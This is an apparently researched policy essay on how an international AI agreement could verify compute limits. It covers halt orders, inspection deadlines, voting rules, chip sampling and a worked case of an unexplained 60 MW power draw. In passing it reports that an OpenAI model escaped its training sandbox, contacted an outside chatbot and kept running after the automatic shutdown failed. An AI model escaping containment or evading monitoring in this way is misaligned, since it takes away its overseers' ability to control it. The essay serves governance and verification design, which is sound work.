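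The draft gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either country could cancel a hold on its own cluster. A state should have no vote on a hold that concerns it, just as it has no vote on a challenge inspection that concerns it under Article IX.

### What 35 seconds would not cover

Companies can already stop their own work quickly. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its central system takes 35 seconds to stop a job's model output after a halt order. The system, which OpenAI describes in *Control Room*, connects every research job in which a model produces output, including output used to train and test other models. Developers can also survive a long interruption. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox,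 the closed environment meant to contain it.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone at OpenAI has decided to stop the job. For an international hold, a foreign body would have to reach an official on duty with the legal power to give the company an order. That order might also have to cover the first stage of training, when a new model mostly learns from existing data. Control Room stops models from producing output, and OpenAI's description does not mention stopping that kind of training.

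Other governments would then need proof that the job had stopped. A rival state would not trust a company's control panel, but it might trust a power meter or an inspector at the site. Governments would also need to know that nobody had copied the latest checkpoint to another data centre and continued the job there. The operator could give inspectors a sealed copy of the checkpoint, and the inspectors could watch the state's other large clusters for a sudden rise in activity.

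Even a company's own emergency stop can fail. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In that time the cluster in the first example would perform 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, over a third of the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

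OpenAI designed Control Room to stop all model output if Control Room goes down. States would probably reject the same design for an international hold, because a broken link to a foreign office could shut down their data centres. A link failure could instead alert inspectors at the site, who would check the cluster in person.

### Would short deadlines produce empty answers?

The strongest argument against short deadlines is that a state can meet them without explaining anything. Russia answered the 45 states' questions about Navalny within two days, but its answers did not settle the matter. A government with one day to reply may send a denial because it has no better answer ready, and an honest government may make mistakes that look like lies a month later.

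A longer deadline would not have made Russia more open, though, and Syria gave false or partial answers for a decade. The way to avoid empty answers is to ask for specific facts. A form with fields for the operator, the number of chips, and the start and end times makes omissions obvious. Inspectors can also check each figure against the preserved records, which they can't do with a general denial. To protect honest states, the form should let any state mark a figure as provisional and correct it without penalty until the full explanation is due.

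Critics of short deadlines are right that a full explanation needs more than a day. A state that had to produce one that quickly would have to guess at its customer's purpose or hand over trade secrets without reading them, so the scheme allows 30 days. A government determined to lie could still fill in the form with figures invented to match its power readings, but this would be harder if it had to commit to them within a day, before it knew what other evidence the inspectors had.

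## What should follow an inadequate answer about AI compute?

If a state's answer leaves an anomaly unexplained, technical experts should see the site's records within days, and an inspection should follow unless a large majority of governments votes to stop it. The most detailed published proposal is weaker because it would let the United States or China block any inspection. A better design could quickly settle most anomalies that have innocent explanations and expose a refusal, but it could not force a great power to let inspectors in.

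### What the published proposals provide

Scher and colleagues set out the fullest procedure. A party that raises a concern with another must also inform the agreement's Director-General and Executive Council. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it. If that fails, the Council can have the agreement's technical body compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The party that raised the concern can also request a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities".

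The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to approve each inspection. The host country would then have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials of another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site, whereas OPCW inspectors can't search people. The country requesting the inspection and the host country would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

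The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so a request could wait for months without anyone breaking a rule. Its articles on disputes and inspections don't define an adequate answer or penalise an abusive request. The Council would apparently also need consensus to find that a state had violated the agreement, so it could not find against the United States or China without that country's own vote.

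The consensus rule works badly alongside the draft's last resort, which lets any party with credible evidence of a violation take "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an American cyberattack on it. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but a government that expects a veto has little reason to wait.

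In another version of the draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article III* gives Council seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and a simple majority can approve an inspection. But the *Summary* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in May 2026 keeps the two-member Council and the unanimity rule.

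Other researchers have concentrated on how to detect violations. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes visits to declared data centres to check chip identifiers and training records, and cites a nuclear arms treaty that allowed a small number of highly structured inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out dispute resolution and penalties, which they treat as a separate subject.

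*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) comes closer to a full procedure. It sketches an agreement between the United States and China in which a joint technical secretariat would compare companies' records of chip use with chip inventories, and would request managed access if the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach and what would follow.

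Governments and companies were at an earlier stage in late 2026. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Days later, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The official text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) contains no duty to answer and no deadline. An incident channel is also better suited to giving a warning than to getting an explanation.

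Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, democratic countries would coordinate with one another, and those countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation, none of which is a procedure for handling doubts between states. The think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concluded that practical arrangements would need more research and testing.

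### Would resident inspectors make questions unnecessary?

Some proposals would station inspectors on site permanently. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of compute use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes full-time auditors in high-risk organisations, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

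A resident inspector could investigate a strange power reading the same afternoon, which would be better than exchanging diplomatic notes. But there would be no resident inspectors at a site that a state has hidden, and inspectors at known sites would still need a procedure for when a company denies them entry. If a government refuses or withdraws access, AI Frontiers proposes falling back on export controls and sabotage, with no intermediate step.

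*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample chips to catch deliberate deception. The framework's designers considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could therefore count chips today but might not detect deception by a skilled state.

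### Who may ask?

An AI agreement would need a technical agency, and its staff should be able to ask questions without waiting for a government. A routine query from an agency sounds less like an accusation than one from a rival.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) goes further and proposes that unusual compute readings trigger challenge inspections automatically. It argues that states don't use challenge inspections against a violator that a great power protects. Syria, which had Russia's support, fits this explanation. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even against countries without such a protector, so this protection can't be the only reason.

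Governments could object to unelected officials questioning them about military and commercial sites. The agency might also go easy on the governments that fund it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council's members, at first the United States and China, pay for the regular budget.

Published triggers would help with both problems. For example, the agency could be required to ask for clarification whenever a site in any country used twice the power its declared work needed. States should keep their own right to ask, because they may have intelligence they can't share with the agency.

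### What must an answer contain, and who judges it?

Article IX leaves open who decides whether an answer is sufficient. An AI agreement could treat an answer as sufficient only if the state fills in every field on the form, its figures match the records the operator preserved, and its explanation accounts for the whole anomaly, within measurement error. If a site used 60 megawatts (MW) and the explanation covers only 20, the answer is inadequate even if it is true.

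*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes ways to enforce American export rules, contains a good model for the inspectors' report. The report would list the number and serial numbers of the chips they checked, any discrepancies, the explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations for further action. Other governments could then see which part of an anomaly was still unresolved.

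The asking state should not be the only judge of the answer, since it may have political reasons to stay dissatisfied. A council of governments would probably divide along political lines. The agency's staff could instead apply the three tests within two days and classify the anomaly as explained, partly explained or unexplained. They would judge only the figures, and the Council would still decide whether the answering state had broken the agreement.

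The staff could make mistakes, especially if the agency can't hire good people. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A government might also have secret evidence that a plausible explanation is false. A finding of "explained" should therefore not prevent a state from requesting an inspection.

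### Should experts get access or only papers?

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would only compile documents and hold meetings at this stage. Like Article IX's experts, it could do little if a state told a consistent false story. At a declared data centre, experts should be able to read the original records and count the chips. The host would already have opened the site to routine inspections, so it would give up little by allowing this. At an undeclared site, experts would need a challenge inspection.

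*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends reviewing the documents first and then checking the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. The sample can be small. If 5% of the chips in a site's register were missing, inspectors who looked for 60 registered chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one missing. If 1% were missing, they would have to look for about 300 for the same chance. Inspectors would still need job records and power readings to work out what the chips had been used for.

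### Should an inspection need approval?

The voting rule matters more than any deadline. The table compares the two published rules with the rule in Article IX for a Council of 15.

| Rule | What an inspection needs | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval by both the United States and China | A refusal by either |
| *Article III* | A majority, or eight votes if all 15 members vote | Too few votes in favour |
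| Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, applied to 15 members | No approval | Twelve votes to block it |

Under the first rule, the United States and China could send inspectors to a third country together, but neither could inspect the other without its consent. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this veto because no agreement would work unless both took part. They would also have American and Chinese inspectors approve every large training run on site, which makes challenge inspections less important at declared data centres. But the veto would weaken verification most at a hidden site, where no inspector is present.

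A blocking rule like the one in Article IX would solve this problem, since neither country could stop an inspection alone. But a great power might never sign such an agreement, because a hostile neighbour could use inspections to learn about military data centres or to disrupt a competitor.

A limit on the number of inspections might make the rule more acceptable. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from seismologists, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. A limit in an AI agreement would also be a political bargain about how much uncertainty each side could accept.

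The limit of 20 inspections per country would create a loophole if states combined it with a blocking rule. A violator's allies could use up the whole allowance early in the year by requesting 20 pointless inspections. The agreement should limit how often each state can request inspections and reserve part of the allowance for the agency.

### How can inspectors protect model weights and customers' data?

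Companies would worry most about their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Inspectors don't need to see the weights to find out how many chips ran and for how long. They could read job records on the operator's screens, with codes in place of customers' names, and take away only a report in a fixed format.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must then give the United States and China everything it receives. The report's contents therefore matter, because any secret an inspector included would reach both governments.

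AI Frontiers considers trade secrets a minor obstacle because states can already steal them by hacking AI companies or bribing employees. This is a fair point about research ideas, which spread quickly anyway. But a thief gets only part of what a company knows and risks being caught, whereas an inspector with access to all its code and messages could legally take everything. Customers' medical or financial records also deserve protection, however poorly a company guards its own secrets.

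Daley warns that better AI tools will let inspectors infer more from the same data, so they might later learn how a company trains its models from a power log that looks harmless today. The agency could delete its copies of the data when it closes a case, but then it could not re-examine them if new evidence appeared.

### What should follow a refusal, and what would deter abuse?

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council could respond to a violation with extra monitoring, the removal of chips or a call for sanctions. All of these need consensus, so they would work only against countries other than the United States and China.

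Automatic consequences would avoid the vote. If a state did not answer, the agency would classify the anomaly as unexplained and could request an inspection. If the state then refused to admit the inspectors, the other members would stop supplying it with AI chips until it let them in. The Council could suspend the penalty by the same three-quarters majority that can block an inspection, for instance if a war made the visit impossible. A ban on chip sales would hurt most countries, because so few companies make advanced chips. It would be a weaker threat against China, which already faces American export controls, or against any country that could make its own advanced chips.

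The agreement should not punish a state just because its suspicion was wrong. It could reserve penalties for forged evidence and for repeated requests that have nothing to do with the agreement. A state that did either could lose its right to request inspections for a year, since a fine alone would do little to deter a rich government.

### An invented case: 60 megawatts at an idle site

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and follows the design above, with a Council of 15. A company has a data centre with 60,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Its government has declared the site idle while engineers replace the cooling system, so the site should draw only about 3 MW. On 10 May the agency receives the grid company's readings, which show that the site drew 60 MW from 1 to 9 May before its power draw fell to an idle level.

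If all 60,000 chips were training at 40% of their top speed, they performed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those nine days and passed the limit on the fifth. The state therefore has only one day to provide the basic facts. It answers that no chip was running and that engineers were testing the new cooling system with load banks, rented electric heaters that imitate the heat of working computers. Data centres do carry out such tests, so the answer is plausible. The table shows two ways the case could end.

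| Date | If the answer is true | If the answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | The agency sends its question at 9 a.m. By 9 p.m. the state has acknowledged it and ordered the company to keep all records | The same |
| 11 May | The state reports a test with 60 MW of heaters | The same |
| 12 May | The rental company confirms that it delivered 60 MW of heaters | The rental company confirms only 20 MW |
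| 13 May | Experts read the meters for each hall and find that the power went to the heaters | The state refuses to show these meter readings, citing trade secrets. The agency classifies the anomaly as partly explained and requests an inspection |
| 14 May | Experts find all 300 chips in their random sample, with no network cables connected | Five Council members vote to block the inspection, seven too few. The state has 24 hours to admit the inspectors |
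| 15 May | The agency closes the case and asks the state to announce future tests in advance | Inspectors find the chips connected and the job records missing. System logs show that someone deleted them on the night of 10 May |
| 9 June | Nothing more is due | The state's full explanation is due |

If the company turns out to have done nothing wrong, it will have shown outsiders some meter readings, a rental contract and a few racks of chips. Nobody will have seen a model or a customer's data, and other governments need not have heard about the question. The disconnected cables are the best evidence of the company's innocence, because the chips could not have trained a large model together while the cables were disconnected.

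In the other ending, 40 MW remain unexplained. That is enough to power about 40,000 chips, which could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in nine days, still more than the limit. The grid readings also show short drops in power at regular intervals. A training run can cause such drops when it pauses to save a checkpoint, but so could engineers switching heaters off and on.

The inspectors can prove that the company deleted records after the order to keep them, though they can't prove from this that it trained a forbidden model. The deletion should be a violation in itself, because otherwise a company with something to hide would always do better by deleting its records. If a model exists, the company may also have copied it elsewhere before the agency sent its first question, and no inspection of this site would find that copy.

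An employee might be able to supply information that the answer left out. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify what AI developers do, and Scher and colleagues propose that governments offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If the site were in China or the United States, and the draft by Scher and colleagues applied, the state would have until 15 May to give its first clarification. It could then veto the inspection, and the missing records might never be found.

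### Which objections can the design answer?

One objection to copying Article IX is that a company can erase digital evidence in minutes. A well-designed agreement can greatly reduce this problem at declared sites. In the invented case, the company deleted its job records but could not alter the grid company's readings or the rental company's invoices. But the owner of a hidden site with its own generators might control every record of the work done there.

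Private companies, not governments, hold most of the facts. The Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same difficulty with the chemical industry, and Scher and colleagues note that the United States dealt with it through a 1998 law and Department of Commerce regulations. Governments could similarly require AI companies to keep records, answer official questions within hours and admit inspectors. Some companies may not resist much. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. But a law can't compel a customer in another country to explain a computing job, and it doesn't help if the government and the company are hiding the violation together.

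The hardest objection to answer is that a great power can stall any procedure. It can reject inspectors one by one, deny them visas or claim that a site is a military secret. Fixed deadlines, a list of inspectors approved in advance and the blocking vote would not force it to let inspectors in, but they would remove many of its excuses. They would also establish when a government had refused, so it could not keep a case open for 17 months by promising to investigate, as Sudan did.

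Whether other countries could do anything about a refusal depends on their power and on what the refusing state wants. AI Frontiers predicts that the United States and China will accept inspections because each would suffer from the other's dangerous AI. Daley is more cautious, arguing that a country that expected a small lead in AI to become a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring, and that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

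Governments would therefore need ways to watch a great power without its permission. Some earlier treaties forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding things from them. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in agreements between two countries. Scher and colleagues include both rules in a draft global agreement. Under these rules, a country that kept inspectors out of a 60 MW site would still have to leave the site's cooling towers visible to satellites.
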